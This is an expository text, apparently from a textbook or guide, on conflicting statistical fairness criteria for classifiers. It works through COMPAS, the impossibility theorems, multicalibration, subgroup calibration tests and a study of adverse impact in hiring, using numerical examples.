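A classifier may satisfy one group criterion and violate another, even when a tester has enough data to measure every rate precisely. This happened with COMPAS, the reoffending score. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which developed it, replied that it was unbiased because its predictions were equally reliable for Black and white defendants.

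COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and searched public records for new arrests over the following two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
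| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Black defendants with no new arrest were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk rating, and white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have a low-risk one. Northpointe emphasised the PPV, which was similar in the two groups. According to ProPublica, the company called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" when groups have different score distributions.

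Changing the cutoff does not settle the dispute. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false positive.

### Why equal PPV leads to unequal error rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this pattern is a matter of arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Of the Np people with a positive label, the classifier finds a share of 1 − FNR, which makes Np(1 − FNR) true positives. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, because the PPV is the share of positive decisions that are correct. Dividing the number of false positives by the N(1 − p) people with a negative label gives

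FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

In the benefits example, group A has a base rate of 30%, a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 50%. Its FPR is therefore 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.5, or 14.3%. Group B has a base rate of 50%, the same PPV and an FNR of 10%, so its FPR is 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.9, or 60%. Both FPRs agree with the confusion matrices.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the ratio of their FPRs equals the ratio of their values of p/(1 − p). For the COMPAS data, this ratio is 1.63. If COMPAS had its overall PPV of 61% and its overall FNR of 37% in both groups, the FPR would be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white ones, so most of the gap ProPublica found would remain.

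The one useful exception is a classifier with no false positives. If the agency could investigate a random half of the claims with errors and none of the correct ones, both groups would have a PPV of 100%, an FPR of zero and an FNR of 50%, whatever their base rates.

The equation also shows how a mistake in the labels affects the two sides' figures. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in constructing the dataset had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error had little effect on the FPR and FNR, because each is calculated only from people with one label. If both stay the same when the reoffending rate is corrected, the equation implies that the overall PPV falls from 61% to about 52%. The correction therefore matters more for the kind of evidence Northpointe used than for ProPublica's.

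### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's equation concerns decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, using three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People with a negative label have the same average score in both groups.
- People with a positive label have the same average score in both groups.

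Kleinberg and colleagues call the last two conditions balance, which extends equal error rates to scores. They prove that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every label perfectly.

1. If a group's score is calibrated, a share s of the people who score s have a positive label. Adding up over all scores, the sum of everyone's scores equals the number of positive labels. In group A, 750 × 0.2 + 250 × 0.6 = 300, which is the number of claims with errors.
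2. Let x be the average score of people with a negative label and y the average score of people with a positive label. The group's overall average score is (1 − p)x + py. By step 1, it is also p.
3. Rearranging gives (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).
4. If both groups have the same x and y, this equation must hold for both base rates. When the base rates differ, that is possible only if x = 0 and y = 1.
5. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so everyone with a negative label must score exactly 0 and everyone with a positive label exactly 1.

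In the benefits example, correct claims have an average score of 0.257 in group A and 0.44 in group B. Claims with errors average 0.40 in group A and 0.56 in group B. Because the score is calibrated but imperfect and the groups have different base rates, their average scores had to differ for correct claims, claims with errors, or both.

When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but it may still fail some of them. Suppose the agency also serves a group C, whose 1,000 claims have the same risks as group A's. The agency knows so little about group C that its software gives every claim in it a score of 0.3. That score is calibrated, since 30% of the claims contain errors. But it fails the other two conditions, because correct claims average 0.3 in group C and 0.257 in group A, and claims with errors average 0.3 in group C and 0.40 in group A. The agency could meet all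 three conditions by giving every claim in group A a score of 0.3 too, but the score would then carry no information about which of these claims contain errors.

The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including human judgment, whether or not the method uses group membership. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a score nearly satisfies all three conditions, either the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect.

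### Demographic parity conflicts with both

A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR is the true positive rate, 1 − FNR. If two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, their selection rates differ by

(difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR).

Demographic parity and equalized odds can therefore both hold only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the classifier selects people with positive labels at the same rate as people with negative labels.

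In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) invent a bank that preselects mortgage applications. A third of experienced workers would repay on time, compared with a tenth of young workers. The bank preselects 30% of each group, and its TPR and FPR are also 30% in each. It therefore satisfies both demographic (or statistical) parity and equalized odds, but it is no better than a lottery at picking applicants who would repay on time. Bargh and colleagues note that many legal and professional frameworks use demographic parity because it needs no labels, and they recommend comparing the groups' base rates before relying on it.

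A classifier can approximately satisfy both criteria, and Smola and Smola calculated how much this limits its performance. For decisions, the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR must be at least (TPR − FPR) times the difference in base rates. With base rates of 30% and 50%, a classifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30% in either group must therefore have a sum of at least 10 percentage points for these two gaps.

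Demographic parity for scores also conflicts with calibration within groups. The average calibrated score in a group equals its base rate, so groups with different base rates cannot have the same distribution of scores. A single threshold can still select the same proportion of each group. If half of one group scores 0.2 and half 0.6, while half of another scores 0.4 and half 0.8, the base rates are 40% and 60%, but a threshold of 0.5 selects half of each group.

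| Criteria | What they require when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Calibration within groups and balance | perfect prediction |
| Predictive parity and equalized odds | no false positives (or no true positives) |
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | decisions unrelated to the label |
| Calibration within groups and equal score distributions | impossible |

### How large is the conflict?

The theorems show when all the violations can be zero, but a tester usually wants to know how large they must be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, answer this for scores that are calibrated over the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. For a yes-or-no label,

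miscalibration + imbalance among negatives + imbalance among positives = mean squared error × difference in prevalence.

Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". The mean squared error is the Brier score. The difference in prevalence is group B's share of the cases with positive labels minus its share of those with negative labels.

In the benefits example, the mean squared error is 0.20. Group B has 500 of the 800 claims with errors (62.5%) and 500 of the 1,200 correct claims (41.7%), so the difference in prevalence is 0.2083. The budget is 0.20 × 0.2083 = 0.0417.

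Each term on the left corresponds to one label and multiplies the difference between the two groups' average scores for that label by a weight. The weight is the share of all claims that have that label, multiplied by group A's share and group B's share of those claims.

- **Correct claims:** the gap is 0.44 − 0.257 = 0.183 and the weight is 0.6 × 0.583 × 0.417 = 0.146, which gives 0.0267.
- **Claims with errors:** the gap is 0.56 − 0.40 = 0.16 and the weight is 0.4 × 0.375 × 0.625 = 0.094, which gives 0.0150.
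- **Miscalibration:** at each score, the gap is the difference between the groups' shares of claims with errors. It is zero at both scores.

The three terms add up to 0.0417. The agency could replace its score with others that divide the total differently.

| Score | Mean squared error | Total | Imbalance, correct claims | Imbalance, claims with errors | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
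| 0.2 or 0.6, as now | 0.20 | 0.0417 | 0.0267 | 0.0150 | 0 |
| 0.3 for all of A, 0.5 for all of B | 0.23 | 0.0479 | 0.0292 | 0.0188 | 0 |
| 0.4 for everyone | 0.24 | 0.0500 | 0 | 0 | 0.0500 |
| Perfect prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving everyone a score of 0.4 removes the imbalance, but the same score then means a 30% risk in group A and 50% in group B. The total also rises, because the score is less accurate.

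The identity comes from splitting a covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities vary together. In the example, the covariance between containing an error and belonging to group B is 0.05. For a score that is calibrated overall, this equals the miscalibration term plus the covariance between the score and group membership. Part of that second covariance arises because group B has more errors and claims with errors score higher. They average 0.50, compared with 0.33 for correct claims, so this part is 0.05 × (0.50 − 0.33), or 0.0083. The remaining 0.0417 is imbalance. If the score predicted perfectly, the two averages would be 1 and 0, and the remainder would be zero.

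A more accurate score therefore shrinks the total. Elzayn and Goldin checked this on four public datasets, including COMPAS, by adding input features to models. The total fell as accuracy rose and stayed close to the predicted value. They also tested fairness methods from two software libraries. Methods that reduced one kind of violation tended to increase another, and they usually raised the total by making the predictions less accurate. This gives an agency worried about unequal treatment a reason to look for better data before it adjusts its scores.

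The terms can be positive or negative, so large violations can cancel and leave a small total. Groups A and C have the same base rate, so their total is zero. Compared with group A, correct claims in group C score higher, which contributes +0.0075, and claims with errors score lower, which contributes −0.0075. A tester should therefore report each term separately. The identity fails if the score is not calibrated overall, as with the software that prints 0.3 and 0.9.

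The criteria conflict less when a model predicts an amount instead of a yes-or-no label. Elzayn and Goldin describe an outcome spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model's inputs show only whether the outcome is above one half, so it predicts 0.75 if it is and 0.25 if not. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, but within each half the outcome is unrelated to group. The predictions are calibrated within groups, and people with the same outcome always get the same prediction, so all the criteria hold even though the model is imperfect and the groups' average outcomes differ.

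### When small gaps are acceptable

The theorems do not necessarily rule out a useful classifier if the tester accepts small gaps. A 2023 study by Bell and colleagues, cited in Dai and Xiao's *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), found many models on real datasets that approximately satisfied several conflicting fairness criteria. Elzayn and Goldin add that satisfying these criteria together became easier in that study as the models became more accurate. Chouldechova's equation shows why. The table gives the FPRs of two groups with the same PPV and FNR.

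| Base rates | PPV | FNR | FPRs | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 60% | 50% | 14.3% and 33.3% | 19.0 |
| 30% and 32% | 60% | 50% | 14.3% and 15.7% | 1.4 |
| 30% and 50% | 95% | 10% | 2.0% and 4.7% | 2.7 |

With a tolerance of 5 points, the second and third classifiers would pass on all three rates. But in the third row, people with a negative label are more than twice as likely to get a false positive in one group as in the other, so a tester who limits the ratio of the rates instead of their difference could fail that classifier.

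### Keeping calibration and relaxing the rest

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) that a calibrated score can sometimes satisfy one balance condition instead of two, but only by making the score worse for the group where it performs better. Their method replaces the scores of randomly chosen members of that group with the group's base rate. This keeps the score calibrated and raises the group's average errors to the other group's level. They proved that no other method can do both with fewer errors if the original scores are the best available.

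The benefits agency could not use this method. It would have to raise the average score of group A's correct claims from 0.257 to group B's 0.44, but even replacing every score in group A with 0.3 would raise the average only to 0.3. If better data lowered group B's average to 0.28, the agency could match it by replacing a random 53% of group A's scores with 0.3. Those claimants would lose useful information about their cases, and nobody in group B would gain.

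Pleiss and colleagues found that the method was also infeasible on the COMPAS data. On income data, equalising the average errors for men and women with high incomes widened the gap between men and women with lower incomes. On heart-disease data, the predictions needed little change because a weighted sum of the two kinds of error was already almost equal between age groups. They concluded that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to relax both. For COMPAS, they recommended collecting more data or better features for Black defendants, for whom the score had the higher weighted error.

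*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), by Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar, applies the two criteria at different stages. The score must be calibrated within groups, and the decisions based on it must have equal error rates. The decision-maker uses one threshold for everyone and does not need to know anyone's group.

The benefits agency could achieve this by changing its scores. In group A, the software would give 0.39 to every claim that now scores 0.6 and to a random 36% of those that now score 0.2. The rest would stay at 0.2. In group B, a random 76% of the claims that now score 0.6 would keep that score, and all other claims would get 0.37. These scores are calibrated in both groups, up to rounding. With a threshold of 0.38, both groups have an FPR of about 45% and an FNR of about 32%.

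This does not contradict the theorems, because the groups differ in PPV (39% in group A and 60% in group B) and still differ in their average scores for each label. The new scores would also increase the agency's mistakes from 600 to about 800 in 2,000 claims. Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that decisions with equal error rates generally differ from the most accurate ones.

The impossibility results also take the base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) considers settings where people respond to the consequences of a decision. In its model, an institution first equalises the error rates by randomising some decisions. It then sets different penalties or rewards for each group until both behave similarly, which equalises the base rates and therefore the PPVs. For example, a benefits agency could fine group B more heavily until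 its members checked their forms as carefully as group A's. The statistical conflict would disappear, but people would pay different fines for the same mistake. This approach cannot work for outcomes that people do not control, such as most diseases.

### Can a longer checklist certify fairness?

Smola and Smola proved in 2026 that no finite list of criteria can certify that a classifier is fair, in the following sense. In the simplest version of the theorem, each criterion requires the average of some function of the input data to be equal in two groups. For demographic parity, the function is 1 if the classifier selects a person and 0 otherwise. If the two groups' data differ in any way but satisfy every criterion on the list, there is always another criterion that they violate.

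The proof treats each criterion as a direction in an infinite-dimensional space, and the difference between the groups' data as a vector. A criterion holds if the vector is perpendicular to its direction. Even if the vector is perpendicular to every direction on the list, its own direction is another criterion, which the groups violate.

Suppose an agency checks only that the average claim is the same size in two groups. In one group, every claim is for £200. In the other, half are for £100 and half for £300. The groups pass the check but differ in their share of claims above £250. The agency could check that share too, but if the data can take infinitely many values, then for any finite list of checks there are groups that pass every check and still differ.

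The extra criterion may or may not matter morally. If the agency investigates every claim above £250, it investigates half of the second group and nobody in the first, which could well matter. But suppose the only remaining difference is that one group tends to file its claims in the morning and the other in the evening, and the agency's software ignores the time. The groups violate the criterion "equal shares of morning claims", and would do so even if the agency investigated no one, but nobody is treated worse as a result.

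The theorem therefore shows that a finite checklist cannot prove that two groups' data are the same. To conclude that such a checklist cannot certify fairness, one must also assume that every difference in the data is unfair, and many are not. Smola and Smola write that whether a difference matters for a particular decision depends on the application, and that a finite list can certify a limited class of criteria. For example, if two groups have the same average for each of ten input features, they also have the same average for every weighted sum of those features.

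The result is most useful as a warning that equal error rates for a score at five thresholds do not guarantee equal error rates at a sixth, which matters if the agency later moves its threshold. On the COMPAS data, the difference that remained after the two most informative criteria was too small to measure, so a short list of criteria can sometimes capture most of what the data show.

### Which criterion should a tester keep?

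Defenders of calibration argue that it gives decision-makers the information they need. If a score of 0.6 meant a 40% risk in one group and a 70% risk in another, decisions based on the score would treat people with different risks alike. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a decision-maker who knew about this difference would have an incentive to treat the groups differently.

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that error rates are a poor guide to discrimination because of a problem called infra-marginality. A decision-maker's treatment of people whose risk is close to the threshold depends on the standard they apply, but error rates also depend on people further from the threshold. Error rates can therefore differ between groups because their risk is distributed differently, even if the same standard applies to everyone.

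In the benefits example, the agency applies the same rule to both groups, and group B's FPR is higher because three times as many of its claims have a 60% risk of error. To lower group B's FPR to group A's 14.3%, the agency could investigate only 24% of group B's higher-risk claims and all of group A's. It would then treat claims with the same risk differently because of their group, and group B's FNR would rise from 10% to 79%.

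In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that none of the common group criteria is necessary for fairness, except possibly calibration within groups. He imagines people who each hold a coin with a known bias and are divided between two rooms. A predictor reads the bias of each coin and uses it as the probability of heads. This seems fair to both rooms, because the predictor uses all the relevant information and ignores which room each person is in. But if the rooms hold different mixtures of coins, the predictions can violate every common group criterion except calibration within groups.

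If one room held 750 coins that land heads 20% of the time and 250 that land heads 60% of the time, and the other held 250 of the first kind and 750 of the second, the error rates would be exactly those of the benefits example. This is a strong argument against requiring equal error rates in every case, but a weaker one for ignoring them, because each person's true risk is rarely known in practice.

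Group C's claims have exactly the same risks as group A's, but the software gives them all a score of 0.3. If the agency lowered its threshold to 0.25, it would investigate every correct claim in group C and only 14.3% of those in group A. The score is calibrated, the base rates are equal and the same threshold applies to everyone, so the disparity comes from the agency's ignorance about group C. Comparing error rates reveals it, but testing calibration does not. Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that calibration is not enough. A lender could produce calibrated scores from applicants' neighbourhoods alone and deliberately ignore information that would help creditworthy people in poor areas.

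In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends comparing error rates. She argues that predictive parity concerns what a decision-maker should believe, whereas fairness concerns how people are treated. In her view, the balance between false positives and false negatives matters because it reflects how the decision-maker weighs the harm of each kind of mistake. In group A, the agency wrongly investigates two correct claims for every three errors it misses. In group B, it wrongly investigates six correct claims for every error it misses. Hellman treats such a difference as a sign of possible unfairness, not proof, so infra-marginality could still explain it.

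Chouldechova's work gives a way to measure the burden this difference places on people. If a positive decision brings a fixed penalty, the average extra burden on innocent people in one group is the penalty multiplied by the gap in FPRs. If an investigation delays a payment by 30 days, claimants in group B who made no mistake wait 13.7 days longer on average than those in group A. This burden exists even if every decision followed the same rule. Whether it is unfair depends partly on why group B's risks are higher and who should bear the consequences of uncertainty.

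Hedden's example also assumes that everyone can see how each coin lands. COMPAS predicts arrests, which are an imperfect record of crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, a score that is perfectly calibrated for arrests will overstate Black defendants' risk of committing a crime. The same bias distorts measured error rates, so it is not a reason to prefer error rates to calibration. However, neither side can assume that a difference in recorded base rates reflects a real difference between the groups.

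Dai and Xiao would keep the conflicting criteria, because each captures a different view of fairness that some of the people affected may hold. This makes sense for reporting, since measuring several rates takes little extra work once the labels exist. But an agency still needs a way to decide which gap to reduce when reducing one widens another. Given the arguments above, it seems reasonable to require calibration where people use the score as a probability, and to treat a large gap in error rates as a reason to investigate its cause.

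A tester may not be able to identify that cause from the outputs alone. If every claim in group C scores 0.3 and 30% contain errors, each claim might really carry a 30% risk, or the software might lack the information to separate safe claims from risky ones. The agency could find out which by collecting better data on group C and checking whether the group's claims then divide into higher and lower risks, as group A's do.

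## How can tests reach subgroups that nobody listed?

A tester can collect better data on a group only after noticing that something is wrong with it. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example where comparing Black people with white people, or men with women, would reveal no difference in the rate of positive decisions. Half of a population is Black and half is white, and half of each race are men. A classifier gives a positive decision only to Black men and white women.

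| Selection rate | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The selection rates are equal by race and by sex, yet no Black woman gets a positive decision. Error rates by race and by sex can miss the same pattern. If the labels were coin flips unrelated to race or sex, the FPR would be 50% for each race and each sex, but 100% for Black men and zero for Black women. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering", whether or not anyone intended it. They found similar violations after applying standard learning methods to real data.

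Calibration can fail in the same way. Suppose that in the benefits example, half of each group's claims that score 0.6 come from women, and the errors are distributed like this:

| Claims scored 0.6 that contain errors | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 of 125 (80%) | 50 of 125 (40%) | 150 of 250 (60%) |
| Group B | 200 of 375 (53%) | 250 of 375 (67%) | 450 of 750 (60%) |
| All | 300 of 500 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

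A score of 0.6 is correct on average for group A, group B, women and men. But within group A, it overstates the risk for men by 20 points and understates it for women by the same amount.

### Too many combinations to check

A tester who thinks of these four combinations can add them to the list. But a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each yes-or-no attribute, so d attributes define 3^d groups. Two attributes give 9 groups, ten give 59,049 and eighteen give about 387 million.

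The number of records needed grows much more slowly. By a standard bound, about 18,400 records are enough to estimate the share of all cases that belong to a certain group and get a positive decision, to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. About 117,000 are enough to do this for all 387 million groups at once. However, an error of 1 percentage point is far too large for a group that makes up only 0.1% of the population. Kearns and colleagues therefore multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so their measure gives little weight to small groups.

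A tester cannot require equal error rates for every possible group, because the claimants whom the agency wrongly investigated are themselves a group, with an FPR of 100%. The tester therefore has to choose a collection of groups in advance, such as all combinations of age band, sex and ethnicity. The usual measure of how rich a collection is is its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its groups can split in every possible way. The VC dimension is 1 for groups defined by a minimum age and 18 for combinations of eighteen yes-or-no attributes.

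The bigger obstacle is computation. Suppose the agency wants to find the group whose FPR is furthest above the overall FPR of 33.3%, weighting each gap by the group's number of correct claims. It can give each correct claim 0.667 points if it investigated the claim and −0.333 if it did not. A group's points then add up to its weighted gap, which for group B is 500 × (0.6 − 0.333), or 133. The group with the highest total has the membership rule that best predicts which correct claims the agency investigates, so searching for the worst-treated group is a learning problem.

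Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing for badly treated subgroups is equivalent in general to learning the best rule, which can be intractable even for simple combinations of attributes. In practice, methods such as logistic regression often find good rules, and a method that learns well on a particular dataset can also audit it. If the search finds a badly treated group, the tester can confirm the result on fresh records, but finding nothing doesn't rule out such a group.

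### Multicalibration

Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a score to be calibrated in every group of a large collection at once. Let g(X) be 1 for members of group g and 0 for everyone else. The multicalibration error is

max over groups g of Σₛ |E[g(X) × 1(R = s) × (s − Y)]|,

where 1(R = s) is 1 if the case scores s and 0 otherwise. For each group, the sum equals the group's ECE multiplied by its share of the population.

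Suppose that scores of 0.2 in the benefits example are calibrated for everyone, and that half of those claims also come from women. Men in group A then make 500 of the 2,000 claims. A quarter of their claims score 0.6, which is wrong by 0.2, so their ECE is 0.05. Weighted by their 25% share of claims, that is 0.0125, and the other three combinations happen to give the same figure. The error is zero if the collection contains only groups A and B, but 0.0125 if it also contains their combinations with sex.

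Calibration within a few separate groups is the simplest case of multicalibration, because a developer can correct the scores in each group independently. This no longer works when groups overlap. A man in group A would get one correction for men and another for group A, and neither would fix the error in the table.

Because the formula weights groups by size, a small error is weak evidence about small groups. A group with 2% of the cases and an ECE of 0.3 contributes only 0.006.

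### How many records does multicalibration take?

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that a developer needs about ε^(−3) records, ignoring logarithmic factors, to learn a score with a multicalibration error of at most ε, compared with ε^(−2) for ordinary calibration. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes about 1,000 times as many records for multicalibration and 100 times as many for ordinary calibration.

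Ordinary calibration needs little data because a developer can give every case the base rate, which requires estimating only one average. In the hardest cases for multicalibration, the groups rule out this shortcut, and the developer has to estimate the true frequency of positives for about 1/ε kinds of case. Each kind takes about ε^(−2) records, so the total is about ε^(−3). This higher rate applies when the number of groups grows, even very slowly, as ε shrinks. With a fixed list of k groups, the rate stays at ε^(−2), because the groups divide the population into at most 2^k cells and the developer can estimate the average in each. With ten groups, though, there can be 1,024 cells to estimate.

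A tester instead measures the error of a score that somebody else built. Okoroafor (2026) studied this task in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, for a score with m possible values and a collection of groups with VC dimension d. The results cover the ordinary error and the stricter swap error, which uses the worst group for each score value separately. Constants and logarithmic factors are omitted here.

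| | Ordinary error | Swap error |
|---|---|---|
| Records that are enough | (d + m)/ε² | d × m/ε² |
| Records that any method needs | √d/ε² | √(d × m)/ε² |
| Searches for the worst group | 2^m | 2m |

The lower bounds mean that halving ε takes at least about four times as many records, whatever the method, and that a richer collection of groups raises the minimum number of records. Estimating the ordinary error of a score with about 1/ε values takes about as many records as learning a new multicalibrated score.

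The last row of the table is often the tighter limit. At each score value, the worst group's risk may be too high or too low, and computing the ordinary error means trying every combination of these across the values. A score with ten values requires 1,024 searches, and one with thirty requires about a billion. Okoroafor proved that for some collections of groups, even closely approximating the ordinary error is NP-hard, although finding the best single group is fast. For these collections, building a multicalibrated score can be easier than checking whether an existing score is multicalibrated.

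A tester can make the problem manageable by rounding the score to about ten values, but this can hide errors that cancel within a bin. A tester can also compute the swap error, which is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a low swap error means that the ordinary error is low too. With ten score values and a VC dimension of 18, the bounds suggest that estimating the swap error takes roughly six times as many records as estimating the ordinary error.

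Sampling noise also inflates these estimates, as it does binned ECE, and taking the maximum over many groups makes this worse. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) uses invented data on peer review and credit risk, with known true probabilities. With about 50 groups in each dataset, the estimated error was positive at every sample size tried, even for the true probabilities. A tester should therefore compare an estimate with simulated results for a perfectly calibrated score, as T-Cal does.

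### A test for hidden miscalibration

Testing whether any subgroup is badly calibrated takes less data than measuring the calibration error in every subgroup. *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of strong calibration, which requires the score to match the true risk for every combination of input values. The null hypothesis is that the score's error never exceeds a stated tolerance. The test can also ignore subgroups below a chosen size.

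The version that looks for underestimated risks works as follows:

1. Split the audit set into two parts.
2. On the first part, train several models to predict each case's residual (label minus score) from its inputs and score.
3. Use each model to predict the residuals in the second part, and sort the cases from the largest predicted residual to the smallest.
4. Go down the list and keep a running total of predicted residual × (label − score − tolerance), stopping when the predicted residuals reach zero.
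5. Record the highest total that any model reaches.
6. Draw new labels for the second part, with score plus tolerance as the probability of a positive, and recompute the highest total. Repeat this many times, and report miscalibration if the real total exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

If a model has found a real subgroup, the subgroup's members are near the top of the list and the total rises steadily through them. After the last member, the total levels off or falls. The test looks for this change point.

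Suppose the second part contains the 1,000 claims that score 0.6, and the tolerance is 0.1. A model has learned that scores are 0.2 too low for women in group A and 0.067 too low for men in group B. The women come first, and each adds 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.02 on average, so the total reaches 2.5 after 125 women. The men's risk is within the tolerance, so each man lowers the total slightly on average, and it ends at about 1.7. If the women's true risk were only 0.7, their total would average zero with a standard deviation of about 1.0, so a peak of 2.5 is fairly strong evidence. A test that used only the final total would lose about a third of the signal.

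The guarantee on the false-alarm rate holds at any sample size, however badly the models predict residuals. Bad predictions only reduce the test's power. Trying more models reduces power only slightly, because the loss grows with the logarithm of their number. Feng and colleagues also give a version that uses every record for both training and testing, by rotating parts of the data between the two roles. Its false-alarm rate is guaranteed only in large samples, but it stayed under control in simulations with as few as 100 records.

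In simulations with ten input variables, the new test had more power than five kinds of existing test at every tolerance. Tests that grouped cases only by score did worst, because cases with the same score can have errors in opposite directions. In the simulations, random forests, which combine many decision trees, were also poor at finding another random forest's errors, so a tester should include models of a different type from the one under test.

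Feng and colleagues then audited two models trained on real data, with a tolerance of 0.05 and between 2,000 and 8,000 records. The first, a random forest that predicts whether patients of a San Francisco hospital will be readmitted within 30 days, overestimated the risk, apparently for a small subgroup. After the score itself, the most useful variable for finding these errors was the number of contacts a patient had with the hospital. The second model, a classifier of toxic social media comments, underestimated toxicity much more widely. The most useful variable after the score was whether a comment concerned Black identities.

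In an earlier version of the paper, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023) audited a random forest that predicts death within a year. They trained it on 250,000 patients and tested it on up to 8,000 others, with a tolerance of 0.025. The new test's rejection rate reached 100%, more than five times that of the other methods. The model underestimated the risk for patients under 60 with a predicted risk above 40%. Nobody knows the true risks in real data, so a high rejection rate shows power only if the miscalibration is real, and the calibration curves by age supported that it was.

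A rejection shows that some subgroup is miscalibrated, but not exactly who belongs to it. The variables that matter most to the test can suggest a subgroup, which the tester should check on new data. A non-rejection means only that these models found no miscalibrated subgroup in a sample of this size. The test can find only subgroups that the recorded inputs describe, so it needs more columns than score, decision, label and group.

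### Slicing by context

Subgroups can also differ in where a classifier makes decisions about them. A vendor may sell a hiring tool to many employers, and each job can have its own pattern of selection. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applicants had played online games made by one vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the client's current employees from random people by how they played, and recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

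The researchers reported adverse impact against a group if its selection rate was below 80% of the highest group's rate (the four-fifths rule used in US employment law) and the difference was statistically significant. With all positions pooled, the tool recommended 52.5% of Black, 53.3% of Asian, 56.8% of Hispanic and 58.3% of white applicants. The lowest rate was 90% of the highest, so no group fell below the 80% threshold. Results for separate positions differed from this pooled result.

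| | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to them | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |

The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications. If the screening for these positions had recommended both groups at the most selected group's rate, about 41,000 more applications would have passed.

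Pooling hides such gaps when they favor different groups in different positions. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of Black and 50% of white applicants for a warehouse job, and 30% and 40% for a finance job. If equal numbers from each group apply to each job, both groups have a pooled rate of 45%, even though the Black selection rate for the finance job is only 0.75 times the white rate. Pooling can also create a gap that exists in no position, if one group applies mainly to jobs with low selection rates. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend measuring each position separately. They note that New York City's guidance for audits of hiring tools appears to merge data from different positions and employers.

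Dividing the data into smaller slices again leads to small samples. The researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, which left 772 positions for Black applicants and 883 for Asian applicants. Because they were testing many positions, they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This reduced the number of positions where they found adverse impact from 136 to 82 for Black applicants and from 46 to 6 for Hispanic applicants.

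The test still has little power in positions with few applicants. Detecting a difference between selection rates of 60% and 45%, a ratio of 0.75, with 80% power takes about 170 applicants per group, so many positions that passed may have had too few applicants to reveal a gap. Conversely, some of the 82 positions may have a true ratio above 0.8, because the significance test checks for any gap, not specifically for a ratio below 0.8.

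About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their figures too low, because it removes affected applicants and whole positions from the count. It is unknown whether the applicants who reported their race had typical results.

Only 0.6% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against women, but 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. The figure for Black women is also higher than the one for all Black applicants, though part of that increase may be noise, because the method compares each group's rate with the highest of many noisy rates.

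The study has no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so it cannot compare error rates or calibration. It also covers only one vendor, and the researchers do not know whom the employers hired. Adverse impact can start an investigation under US law, but it does not by itself make a practice illegal.

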